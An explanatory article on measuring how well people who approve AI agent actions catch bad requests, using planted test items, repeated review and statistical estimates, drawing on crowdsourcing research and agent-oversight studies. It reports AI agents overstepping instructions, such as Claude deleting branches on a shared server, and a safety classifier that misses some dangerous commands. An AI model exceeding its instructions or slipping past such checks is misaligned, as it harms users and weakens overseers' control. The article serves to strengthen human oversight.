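# Quality control for people who sign off AI actions: planted test items, repeated review and estimates of validator accuracy

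## What happens when an AI system asks a person to validate an action?

AI agents are programs, most of them built on large language models, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages, changing records and paying bills. Companies that use them rarely want every action to go unchecked, so they often make the agent stop before certain steps and ask a person to approve or refuse. This person is the validator. The action goes ahead only with the validator's recorded approval, which is called the sign-off.

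The large agent platforms all have some way of asking a person to validate an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives two examples. OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk jobs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user simply to confirm an action, or let the user change its details before it runs.

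Validators sometimes approve a bad request, meaning a proposed action that a careful, informed validator would refuse, or block an acceptable one. Estimating how often a given person makes each mistake is a quality control problem. Researchers have studied a similar problem for well over a decade in crowdsourcing, where clients hand out small tasks to large numbers of strangers online.

### One request from start to finish

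Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent matches an invoice to an order and works out how much to pay and into which account. Whether it then pays or asks a person first depends on how the developers built the system. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on designing software around agents, lists several ways to bring in a human. The developers can write a rule that requires review for a type of action, such as any payment. The agent can ask for review when it is uncertain. The software that coordinates the agents can also call for review when something about the whole job looks odd, such as mounting costs.

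The choice of route affects which actions the validator sees. A rule that sends every payment for review includes the ones where the agent is confident but wrong. A person would never see those payments if the agent asked only when it was unsure.

*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the sequence in detail. Its "agent-to-human" protocol is meant to let agents look up and contact people in the same way they already contact other software. An agent contacts a person when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold, when the step is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allotted steps. The paper gives transferring funds as an example of an irreversible step, so the invoice agent would have to ask.

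The agent searches a directory of "Human Cards" to find someone. Each card lists a person's name, role, expertise tags such as "legal_approver", contact channels and availability. The agent then sends a message with a one-line summary, a longer explanation and a set of options, which appear as buttons in a workplace chat program such as Slack, and pauses until the person answers. When the person clicks "Approve", the software turns the click into a record with four fields: an identifier for the exchange, an identifier for the person, the decision ("APPROVED") and feedback, which is empty in Liang and colleagues' example. The agent treats this record like any other tool output and continues.

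If the person approves the action, the AI system usually carries it out. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents ask before acting, and in a follow-up, the experimenters sent a fixed approval to agents that had stopped to ask. Across the eight models with complete data, the agents went ahead in 66.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Every tool call used the tool the agent had asked about, and people who audited 40 of the calls judged all 40 equivalent to the original proposal. It is reassuring in one way that the agents did what they had asked permission to do, but it also means that a mistaken approval will usually lead to the action unless the company has added another check.

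### What the answer does not contain

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of the person as a component further. Its framework borrows from the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents call outside tools, and presents people to the agent as more such tools. The agent runs the job, splits it into parts and calls a person when it needs one. Each person has a profile that describes their capabilities (judgement, creativity, the ability to act in the physical world), information (expertise, private facts, preferences) and authority (which decisions need their approval). Tang and colleagues add that "tool" describes how the work is coordinated and does not reduce human authority or responsibility.

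Thirty-two people tried the framework, half by planning trips and half by writing story outlines. Each person did one task with the Human Tool agent, which could call on them, and a comparable task in which they led an ordinary assistant. The trip plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with the Human Tool agent and 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. That is a good result for joint work, but it has little bearing on sign-off, because the participants supplied preferences and ideas, and the experiment did not measure whether they would refuse a proposal they should refuse. Their profiles also came from a questionnaire they filled in about themselves beforehand, so the system would have treated anyone who overrated their own expertise as an expert.

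There is less evidence for A2H. Liang and colleagues illustrate it with one simulated case, in which an engineer called Bob reviews the changes to a failing online service and approves a restart. The case includes no bad request, so it doesn't test whether Bob would catch one.

With either format alone, the agent and the company cannot tell how good an answer is. The response is the same string, "APPROVED", whether the person spent five minutes on the invoice or barely looked at it. The Human Card has a place for expertise but none for a track record. The communications company Twilio has published a separate protocol, also called A2H. Twilio's *Introducing A2H* (2026) says that each approval comes back with a cryptographic signature, so that the company receiving it can later prove who consented to which transaction. The signature does not show whether the person was right to approve it.

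The message also limits what a validator can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail. If the summary reads "Pay the March delivery invoice, $8,400" and leaves out the account number, even an attentive validator will not notice that the account belongs to somebody else. The same paper argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, among other things, rather than only check that an approval button exists. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if approvals are a formality, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the firm's policy allows.

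### How crowdsourcing clients dealt with the same problem

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) defines crowdsourcing as outsourcing a piece of work to a crowd through an open call. A client posts tasks on a platform, and workers complete them, usually for money. Typical tasks are labelling images and transcribing or translating text. The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and paid a few cents a task, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026). Amazon advertised it as "Human intelligence through an API" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another), so software that calls a person and gets a structured answer back has existed for about twenty years.

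The clients did not know who was answering. Daniel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to workers' unknown or varied skills and motivations. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022) describes "spam workers", who want the most money for the least effort and may answer without looking at the question. Other workers try honestly but misread the instructions. In one sorting task, some ticked "junk mail" when the client had told them to tick "normal mail", so their answers were reversed. A client cannot detect these problems from a single answer, because a guess and a considered judgement have the same format.

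Clients and researchers came up with three main remedies:

- Planted items: the client mixes in some tasks whose right answers it already knows, unannounced, and scores each worker on those.
- Redundancy: the client gives the same task to several workers and combines their answers, most simply by majority vote.
- Estimation of worker accuracy: a statistical model works out from the pattern of agreement and disagreement which workers are reliable and which answers are probably right, even when the client knows none of the answers in advance.

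This kind of statistical estimation first appeared in 1979, before the internet platforms, as a way to get a more reliable diagnosis from the differing opinions of several doctors.

Crowdsourcing and the review of AI output inside companies have already overlapped to some extent. Augmented AI, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sends a machine-learning prediction to a human reviewer under certain conditions, for example when the model's confidence is too low. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs* lists three kinds of reviewer that clients can choose: Mechanical Turk workers (until the closure), outside vendors, or the client's own employees. In 2020 the service began to attach a unique worker ID to every answer from an employee. According to AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI enables quality control via metadata* (2020), the ID was meant to let clients analyze the answers, identify outliers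 and train their staff, but clients had to do this work themselves.

### A stranger or an employee

An agent can call on two kinds of people. One is a stranger hired through a marketplace. The most talked-about example is RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, explains how it works. A developer connects an agent to the site. The agent searches the listed people by location and hourly rate, then messages one of them or posts a "bounty" to which people can apply. The platform holds the payment until the worker has sent proof, typically a photo with a time or location stamp, and the agent has checked it. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

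The work is mostly errands and small online jobs. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) audited 779 listings from a single day in May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Nearly half (48.5%) required the worker to do something in the physical world, and 37.1% called for a photo as proof. Software does not appear to do most of the hiring, since 676 of the listings were labelled as having a human client and only 72 as having an agent or bot, though the labels come from users or the platform and may be wrong.

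The marketplace is a poor model for sign-off, if only because a photo can show that someone went to a shop but nothing comparable can show that someone thought properly about a payment. A stranger may also see too little to judge an action. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer who signed up to the site, warns that an agent can split a job into errands so small that no worker knows what the whole job is for. Companies often cannot show outsiders the relevant facts either. AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* told clients not to share confidential or personal information with that workforce, which would rule out most invoices.

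The other kind of validator is an employee of the firm that runs the agent. An employee can open the order records, may know the supplier, and can have actual authority to commit the firm's money. The validator of a consequential action will therefore usually be an employee, and employment changes what the firm can reasonably do with their test score.

### Catch rate, false refusal rate and prevalence

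In the invoice example, suppose that the agent sends 2,000 payment requests a month to five employees, 400 to each. Of these, 20 (1%) are bad because of duplicate invoices, wrong amounts or account numbers that a fraudster has swapped. These figures are invented to illustrate what a firm can and cannot learn about its validators.

Three quantities matter:

- **Prevalence** is the share of all requests that are bad, in this case 1%.
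- **Catch rate** is the share of bad requests that a validator refuses.
- **False refusal rate** is the share of acceptable requests that a validator refuses.

Catch rate and false refusal rate describe the validator, while prevalence is the share of bad requests among those the validator reviews. Prevalence depends partly on which actions the firm sends for review. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. If that filter works at all, bad requests will make up a larger share of what reviewers see than if every action were reviewed.

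Each employee in the example gets about four bad requests and 396 acceptable ones a month. The table shows the results that four employees with different habits would get.

| What the employee does | Approval rate | Answers that are right | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses four acceptable requests and no bad ones | 99% | 98% | 0% | 1% |
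| Refuses exactly the four bad requests | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses three bad requests and eight acceptable ones | 97.25% | 97.75% | 75% | 2% |

An employee who approves every payment is right 99% of the time but stops none of the four bad ones. A colleague who stops three of them but also holds up eight good payments is right less often. A firm that ranked its validators by their share of right answers would therefore place someone who never reads the requests above someone who prevents most of the losses.

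The approval rate is even less informative. Two of the employees approve exactly 99% of requests, and one of them catches every bad payment while the other catches none. Writing *p* for prevalence, *c* for catch rate and *f* for false refusal rate:

approval rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

The firm can read the approval rate, on the left-hand side, off its logs, but it cannot solve one equation for the three unknowns on the right. If 1% of requests are unacceptable, a validator who catches all of them has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than a validator who catches none. Wrongly refusing one in a hundred acceptable requests lowers the rate by about as much. The firm therefore cannot tell from the approval rate alone, however carefully measured, whether anyone is reading the requests.

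The firm could get a reasonable idea of the false refusals, because there are few refusals to recheck and somebody will probably complain if a good payment gets stuck. The bad payments that a validator missed are harder to find, because they are unmarked among nearly 400 approvals per employee per month. Some will be found later, when a supplier asks where the money went or an auditor finds the same invoice twice, but others may never be found.

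## How do test items with known answers measure a validator?

Rechecking a random sample of approvals is one way to find bad payments that a validator missed. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) works out the statistics of such manual checks for data labelling, including how many items to inspect for a given level of confidence and precision. This method would be slow for payments. If a validator approved all 400 requests in a month and four were bad, an expert who rechecked 100 of them would find one bad payment on average, and would find none in about one month out of three.

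The firm makes the planted bad requests itself, so it knows how many the validator saw without having to search for them, and only has to count the refusals.

### The procedure in crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing clients create items whose right answers are certain, mix them into the real work, and score each worker on them. They use the scores to exclude workers, retrain them, or give their answers less weight when combining answers from several people.

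*MultiProSE* (2025), a project that labelled Arabic texts for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, set aside 5% of its texts, about 400, as items with known answers. Two experts in Arabic reviewed these items. The project told annotators when they got one wrong, and it threw out everything submitted by any annotator whose "trust score" was below 70%.

Excluding a worker is expensive. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing*, note that platforms typically discard every answer from a worker they remove, so other workers have to answer the same questions again. When validators approve payments, exclusion may also come too late, because a firm may not be able to get its money back the way a client can delete a wrong label. When a validator scores badly, the firm therefore needs to recheck that person's recent approvals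 as well as decide what to do about the validator.

### Entry tests, hidden items and visible items

Clients put items with known answers in a quiz that workers must pass before they start, or hide them among the real items later. According to Jin and colleagues, platforms use the quiz to keep out unqualified people and the hidden items to remove people who do poor work after passing it.

Someone who takes an entry test knows it is a test, so the score shows what they can do when they try. A spam worker can concentrate for 20 questions and then start clicking at random. For sign-off, the more worrying case is probably a competent employee who passes any entry test and stops reading the requests three months later. Only test items hidden among the real requests would detect this.

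A client can also reveal the test items by telling workers straight after each one whether they got it right. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) describe a system that combined this feedback with an entry test. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether products matched a shopper's search. They first had to get through 20 training items, and then saw five more for every 20 search results they judged. The system explained the right answer after each mistake, warned workers with low accuracy, and blocked them if they did not improve.

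There is good evidence that visible items can improve people's work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. Workers did worse on photographs with more faces. Of the five remedies the researchers tried, only visible items helped. The other four were paying per face, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting up the task, and having workers improve on each other's answers. The best version of visible items tested workers at the start and during the work, with warnings and bonuses attached, and raised accuracy by 7.5% compared with using no visible items.

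A firm could train validators in the same way, for example by showing them, straight after an approval, that the account number did not match the supplier's. But Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, warn that training can bias the results towards the examples selected. A validator who has just seen ten duplicate invoices may look for duplicates and neglect the account numbers.

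Visible items are also less useful for measurement, because the validator's catch rate changes as they learn. The feedback reveals which request was planted, so the firm cannot reuse that item with the same person. It makes sense to keep one set of items for training and a separate, hidden set for measurement.

### Why the firm must plant acceptable requests too

If every planted item were bad, a validator who refused everything would get a perfect score while blocking all of the firm's payments. The firm therefore also needs to plant items that the validator should approve, and to score the two kinds separately.

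Separate scores also expose the opposite habit of approving everything. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a real crowdsourcing worker who rated almost all websites G, for general audiences. The worker was right on an estimated 99.9% of the sites that really were G and on only 0.8% of the X-rated ones.

Workers can also learn which answer is usually right and lean towards it. Le and colleagues tested this with a task of judging search results, in which 82.67% of the right answers were "Not Matching", so anyone who always gave that answer would score about 83%. They gave five groups of workers training items in which the share of "Not Matching" answers ranged from 8% to 84%.

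Workers whose training items had the same skew as the real ones (84%) had the highest individual accuracy, but their 79% was still below the 84% they could have got by always giving the common answer. Majority votes were most accurate in the group trained on a more balanced mix (47.3% "Not Matching"), at 87.67%, compared with 85% in the group with the matching skew. These differences are small and come from one experiment, so they are weak evidence for any exact mix. The concern about skew still applies to validators, because 99% of the requests they see are acceptable and they have every reason to expect the next one to be acceptable too.

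The firm will need fewer planted acceptable requests than planted bad ones, because it already has plenty of real acceptable requests and can recheck the few that a validator refuses. If a validator refuses 8 of 396 acceptable payments in one month, the estimated false refusal rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%. The firm should still plant some acceptable requests that look a little odd, such as an unusually large order that a manager had approved. Otherwise, a validator who suspects that a request is planted will also know to refuse it.

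### How much a firm can learn from eight items a month

Suppose the firm plants bad requests as 2% of each employee's 400 monthly requests, or eight a month, and one employee catches six. The natural estimate of the catch rate is 6/8, or 75%. The usual model is the binomial distribution, which assumes that the employee has the same probability *c* of catching each item and that one result does not affect the next. Catching six of eight is then quite likely for many values of *c*, and a confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the result reasonably well.

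The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Here that would run from 45% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves much better with small numbers. For *k* catches out of *n* planted items, with *p̂* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The table shows the result for the employee who caught six of eight and for two larger samples.

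| Planted bad requests | Caught | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval | Time needed at eight a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 41% to 93% | 1 month |
| 30 | 24 | 80% | 63% to 90% | about 4 months |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% | about a year |

After one month, the firm cannot tell whether this employee misses more than half of bad payments or fewer than one in ten. A pass mark would produce many mistakes. If the firm required six catches out of eight, a validator who catches 80% of bad requests in the long run would fail about one month in five, and one who catches only half would pass about one month in seven.

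Eight items are, however, enough to identify a validator who approves everything without reading the requests, though far too few to rank validators who do read them. Someone who approves everything would catch none of the eight, and the interval for their catch rate would run from 0% to about 32%. A validator with a true catch rate of 75% would miss all eight about once in 65,000 months.

Bayesian updating is a convenient way to keep a running estimate. The firm describes its beliefs about the catch rate with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters that work like counts of catches and misses. Beta(1, 1) treats every catch rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After each month the firm adds the catches to the first number and the misses to the second:

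Beta(*a*, *b*) → Beta(*a* + catches, *b* + misses)

Six catches and two misses turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(7, 3). Its average is 7/10, or 70%, and 95% of the probability lies between about 40% and about 93%, much like the Wilson interval. The distribution also gives the firm probabilities that are more useful for a decision, such as a 9% chance that the employee catches fewer than half of bad requests and a 26% chance that they catch more than 80%. If the employee catches seven of eight the next month, the distribution becomes Beta(14, 4), with an average of 78% and a 95% interval of 57% to 93%.

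A firm whose earlier validators caught about 80% of test items might instead start a new validator's estimate at Beta(8, 2). Catching six of eight items in the first month would then move the estimate to Beta(14, 4). The extra precision comes entirely from an assumption based on other people's results. Relying on it seems fine for deciding how much to monitor a new validator but unfair as grounds for discipline.

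Both methods treat all planted items as equally hard. An employee who catches six of eight may have caught six obvious duplicates and missed the only two swapped account numbers. The 75% catch rate would then combine 100% on duplicates with 0% on swapped account numbers, so it would poorly predict how the employee would do against a fraudster who swaps account numbers. The firm should report results by type of error, but each estimate would then be based on even fewer items.

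### Why not plant more?

The firm could get its answer faster by planting more than eight bad requests a month, but eight is already double the four real ones. Collecting 100 results in a single month would mean adding 100 bad requests to an employee's normal 400, so about one request in five would be bad. Finding problems that often is a different task from finding one in a hundred requests, and the catch rate from the first may not apply to the second. Spreading the planted requests over a year avoids this, but by the end the oldest results are a year old.

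The crowdsourcing literature has a rule of thumb for the number of planted items, which is the square root of the number of answers each worker gives. For 400 requests that would be 20. The rule comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, who studied people estimating quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker consistently guesses too high or too low by some amount. The client estimates that bias from *k* planted items, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and averages the corrected answers of several workers. If each worker answers ℓ items in total, the expected squared error of the result is proportional to:

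(1 + 1/*k*) / (ℓ − *k*)

Adding planted items makes the top of the fraction smaller by improving the correction, but it also makes the bottom smaller by using up answers that could have gone to real items. The best compromise is *k* ≈ √ℓ planted items. If workers also differ in how erratic their guesses are, the best number is up to about 1.7 times as large. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that the prediction fitted well for forecasts of American football games but was somewhat too low for students' guesses of household prices.

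The square-root rule is designed to minimize the error in the combined answers of many workers, not to measure each worker's accuracy, which is what the firm needs. It also assumes that every planted item replaces a real one, but the firm has to process all 400 payments regardless. If 10 of the 20 planted items were bad and the employee caught eight of them, the interval for the catch rate would run from 49% to 94%, so a firm that follows the rule should not expect a usable score for an individual.

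By pooling its five employees' results, the firm can learn within a month or two whether its approval step works in general. Together the employees see 40 planted bad requests a month, and if they catch 32, the interval for the team's catch rate is about 65% to 90%. Comparing individuals fairly takes far more items, a problem that airports have also faced with their X-ray screeners.

### How validators come to recognize planted items

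All of these calculations assume that the validator treats planted items like real ones, which stops being true when the same items keep coming back. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues note that a small pool of planted items causes problems because workers notice the repeats and flag them. Le and colleagues had run similar tasks many times over the year before their experiment and were concerned that some workers might remember the answers. They used training items that had never appeared on a crowdsourcing platform. They also reversed the skew of the answers, because about 80% had been "Matching" in earlier rounds.

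If the firm draws each employee's eight monthly test items at random from a pool of 50, without tracking who has seen what, an employee has a 45% chance of seeing the same item twice in the first month. To avoid repeats, the firm needs about 100 new bad requests a year for each employee. Giving everyone the same 100 is risky because colleagues who sit next to each other may discuss them.

Recognition makes the score too high. If a validator recognizes a share *q* of the planted bad requests and refuses all of those, the firm will measure a catch rate of:

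*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*

A validator who catches 50% of errors but recognizes 40% of the planted items as tests will appear to catch 70%. Collecting more data only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

The pool therefore constantly needs new items, and writing each one by hand would be slow. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier work by Oleson and colleagues, who used a program to generate new items. A firm could similarly take past payments that an expert has verified and change one detail in each, such as the amount or the last digits of the account number. Somebody should check the altered items, because a program that always changes the same field would create a pattern that validators could learn.

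### Paying a bonus for planted items

A firm might also use the scores to motivate validators. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyze a company that pays annotators a bonus for doing well on planted items. The company cannot see how much effort an annotator puts in, so it estimates the effort from *n* planted items and pays the bonus if the estimate is above a threshold. The annotator knows the rules and chooses the level of effort that best balances pay against exertion.

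The model assumes that workers dislike risk, that each extra unit of effort is harder for them than the last, and that the company gains less from each further improvement in quality. Pay has an upper and a lower limit. Workers must also put the same effort into planted items as into real ones, so they must be unable to tell the two apart. Risk aversion is essential to the result because a single planted item would be enough to motivate workers who did not mind uncertainty about their bonus.

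Liu and colleagues prove that with strategic workers, the chance of wrongly denying them the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) as the company plants more items. If workers' effort were fixed well above the threshold, that chance would shrink exponentially. The difference arises because a more precise test lets a worker relax to just above the threshold and still be fairly sure of passing, which cancels much of the gain in precision. The gap between what the company gets and what it could get if it saw effort directly shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(*n* log *n*). As a rough guide, going from 8 items to 100, about twelve times as many, would cut the bound on this gap by a factor of only about five.

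Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers, two of them planted, and picked the safer answer in each pair. Participants received £1, plus £0.50 if they got both planted pairs right. The planted pairs looked like the others for half of the participants, while for the other half they contained an instruction to select a particular answer, which is a common attention check in surveys.

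Among people given the realistic items, those who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who made a mistake were correct on 81.1%. Among people given the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Realistic items seem to separate careful from careless people somewhat better, but the comparison is imprecise because each half had only 45 people. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everybody was offered one.

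### What a planted AI action needs

Liu and colleagues conclude from their model that planted items should have answers that are as certain as possible, and that they should look like the real items and follow the same distribution. To find items with certain answers, they choose those on which a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer, is most confident. In sign-off work, these items may also be the easiest for people. If so, the firm would overestimate how many difficult cases its validators catch. Altering the account number on a verified payment is better because the firm knows the new number is wrong, however hard the error is to spot.

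The validator must also have enough information to work out the right answer. Suppose a planted request contains a swapped account number. If the approval message omits the number and the validator can't look it up elsewhere, failing to catch the swap reflects the omission rather than the validator's accuracy. Before using an item, the firm could ask two experienced colleagues to judge it with the same information the validator will have, and drop it if they disagree.

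The advice about matching the distribution has one exception: the share of bad items should be higher than in the real payments. If only 1% of planted items were bad, as with the real payments, 100 planted items would include only one bad request. Everything else should match, including the channel, the timing and the agent's wording. The most careful validators are the hardest to convince because they will open the order records. If the invoice refers to an order that does not exist, they will refuse it for the wrong reason or realize that it is a test, so the firm has to create supporting records or build the item on a real order.

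Finally, a planted bad action must have no way to take effect, even if the validator approves it. This is rarely a concern in crowdsourcing, where a wrong label on a planted image does no harm, but an AI agent will usually carry out whatever a person approves. Tests of the agents themselves face the same problem. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) places an AI agent in a simulated company whose records include material planted to mislead it. A gateway between the agent and the company's systems blocks and records every change the agent attempts, so its mistakes have no consequences. The benchmark also includes legitimate requests and counts refusing them as a violation, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

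A firm could put a similar gateway between its approval screen and its payment software. The gateway would keep a list, hidden from the validator, of planted unacceptable requests. It would record the validator's answer to each one and block the payment even if the validator approved it. Planted acceptable requests are simpler, because the firm can use real payments that an expert has already checked and let them go through as normal.

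The gateway cannot stop what the validator does outside the system. A validator who refuses a suspicious payment may well phone the supplier or alert the fraud team, so the firm will have to tell the validator quickly that the payment was a test. It cannot use that item again afterwards.

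## How often do people catch a bad request planted among an AI agent's requests?

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one of Claude Code's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

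Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 12% to 16%, so sampling error does not explain the low figure. Anthropic also tested its "auto mode", in which a model called a classifier decides whether an action is safe, instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers refused only six of those it allowed. The software developer Simon Willison notes that 11% of the commands would still have got through.

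The testers did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

The five employees in the invoice example would stop about three of the 20 bad payments each month if they caught them at the testers' overall rate. But approving payments is different work from approving commands, and the experiment's design limits what a firm can conclude from it.

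### One planted item per person

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can estimate the catch rate for the group but not for any individual tester. A tester who missed the command scored 0 out of 1, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 79% for that person's catch rate.

The average could also describe two different populations. Every tester may have had the same 13.6% chance of noticing the command, or 13.6% of them may read every prompt and always notice, while the others never look. If only some people read carefully, a firm could give them the approval work, but if everyone has the same low chance, choosing different people will not help.

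Giving each person eight planted items would show whether everyone has the same 13.6% chance of catching one or a careful minority catches them all. If everyone had the same chance, about 31% of people would miss all eight and almost nobody would catch all eight. With a careful minority, about 86% would miss all eight and 14% would catch them all.

One advantage of using a single planted command is that the testers had no chance to learn what one looks like, so recognizing the test is unlikely to have inflated their score.

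Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe prompts. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused at that rate regardless of content, that would account for about 32 of the 143 refusals. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the experimenters chose the moment of the swap at random, or how many testers got past 50 prompts. Those who did may have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

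### Which way the design might push the number

The unfamiliar environment probably lowered the catch rate. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose and may not have known which files mattered. Some may have approved a destructive command that they would have refused on their own laptops, because they assumed, correctly, that it could do no real damage.

The swapped command in the experiment was obviously dangerous, which probably raised the catch rate. It may also have been unrelated to the work in progress, which would have given anyone reading it another clue. Real bad requests are often harder to spot because they look like a sensible next step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). Claude tried to delete branches on the shared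 server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. To catch this, a validator has to compare the command with what the user wanted.

Knowing about the evaluation could have led testers to catch more or fewer bad requests. People tend to take more care when someone is watching, but testers who thought the study was about coding may have hurried through the prompts to get back to the coding.

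Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the result in the article announcing auto mode as the new default. The vendor recorded the decisions, which leaves less room for bias in the counting. The choice of blatantly dangerous commands is a bigger concern, because the classifier was built to block them. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's comparison may therefore overstate how well the classifier would do on subtler requests.

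Together, these features make 13.6% a poor forecast for any particular firm. But working on real code would have to make a very large difference for the testers to reach the 75% or 80% assumed in the earlier examples.

### Approval rates in real use

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March report, and 97% according to the August article. Anthropic suggests that many users click through without reviewing each command. That may well be true, but, as in the invoice example, the approval rate alone cannot show it. The rate may have risen because Claude made fewer bad requests or because users paid less attention.

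The figures for plans are more informative. Claude Code can present a plan for a whole job before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. But a user may reject a plan just because they want the job done differently, which means the 39% doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of permission prompts, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software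 practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But this was not an experiment, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

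### People who had time to check

A tester who approves a command within seconds may not have read it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that gave people several minutes. Two of the studies asked them directly whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, used Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser and displays a record of its steps. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

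In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and three of those six participants noticed.

The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested with different questions, so some of the gap may be due to their difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

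For the final study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist, with links to the supporting evidence. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four. The results use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

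| Outcome | Old display | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface may have helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. Accuracy rose only because false refusals fell from two to none. People who missed an error also became more confident. The sample is tiny, but the result is a good reason not to judge an approval screen by how confident its users feel.

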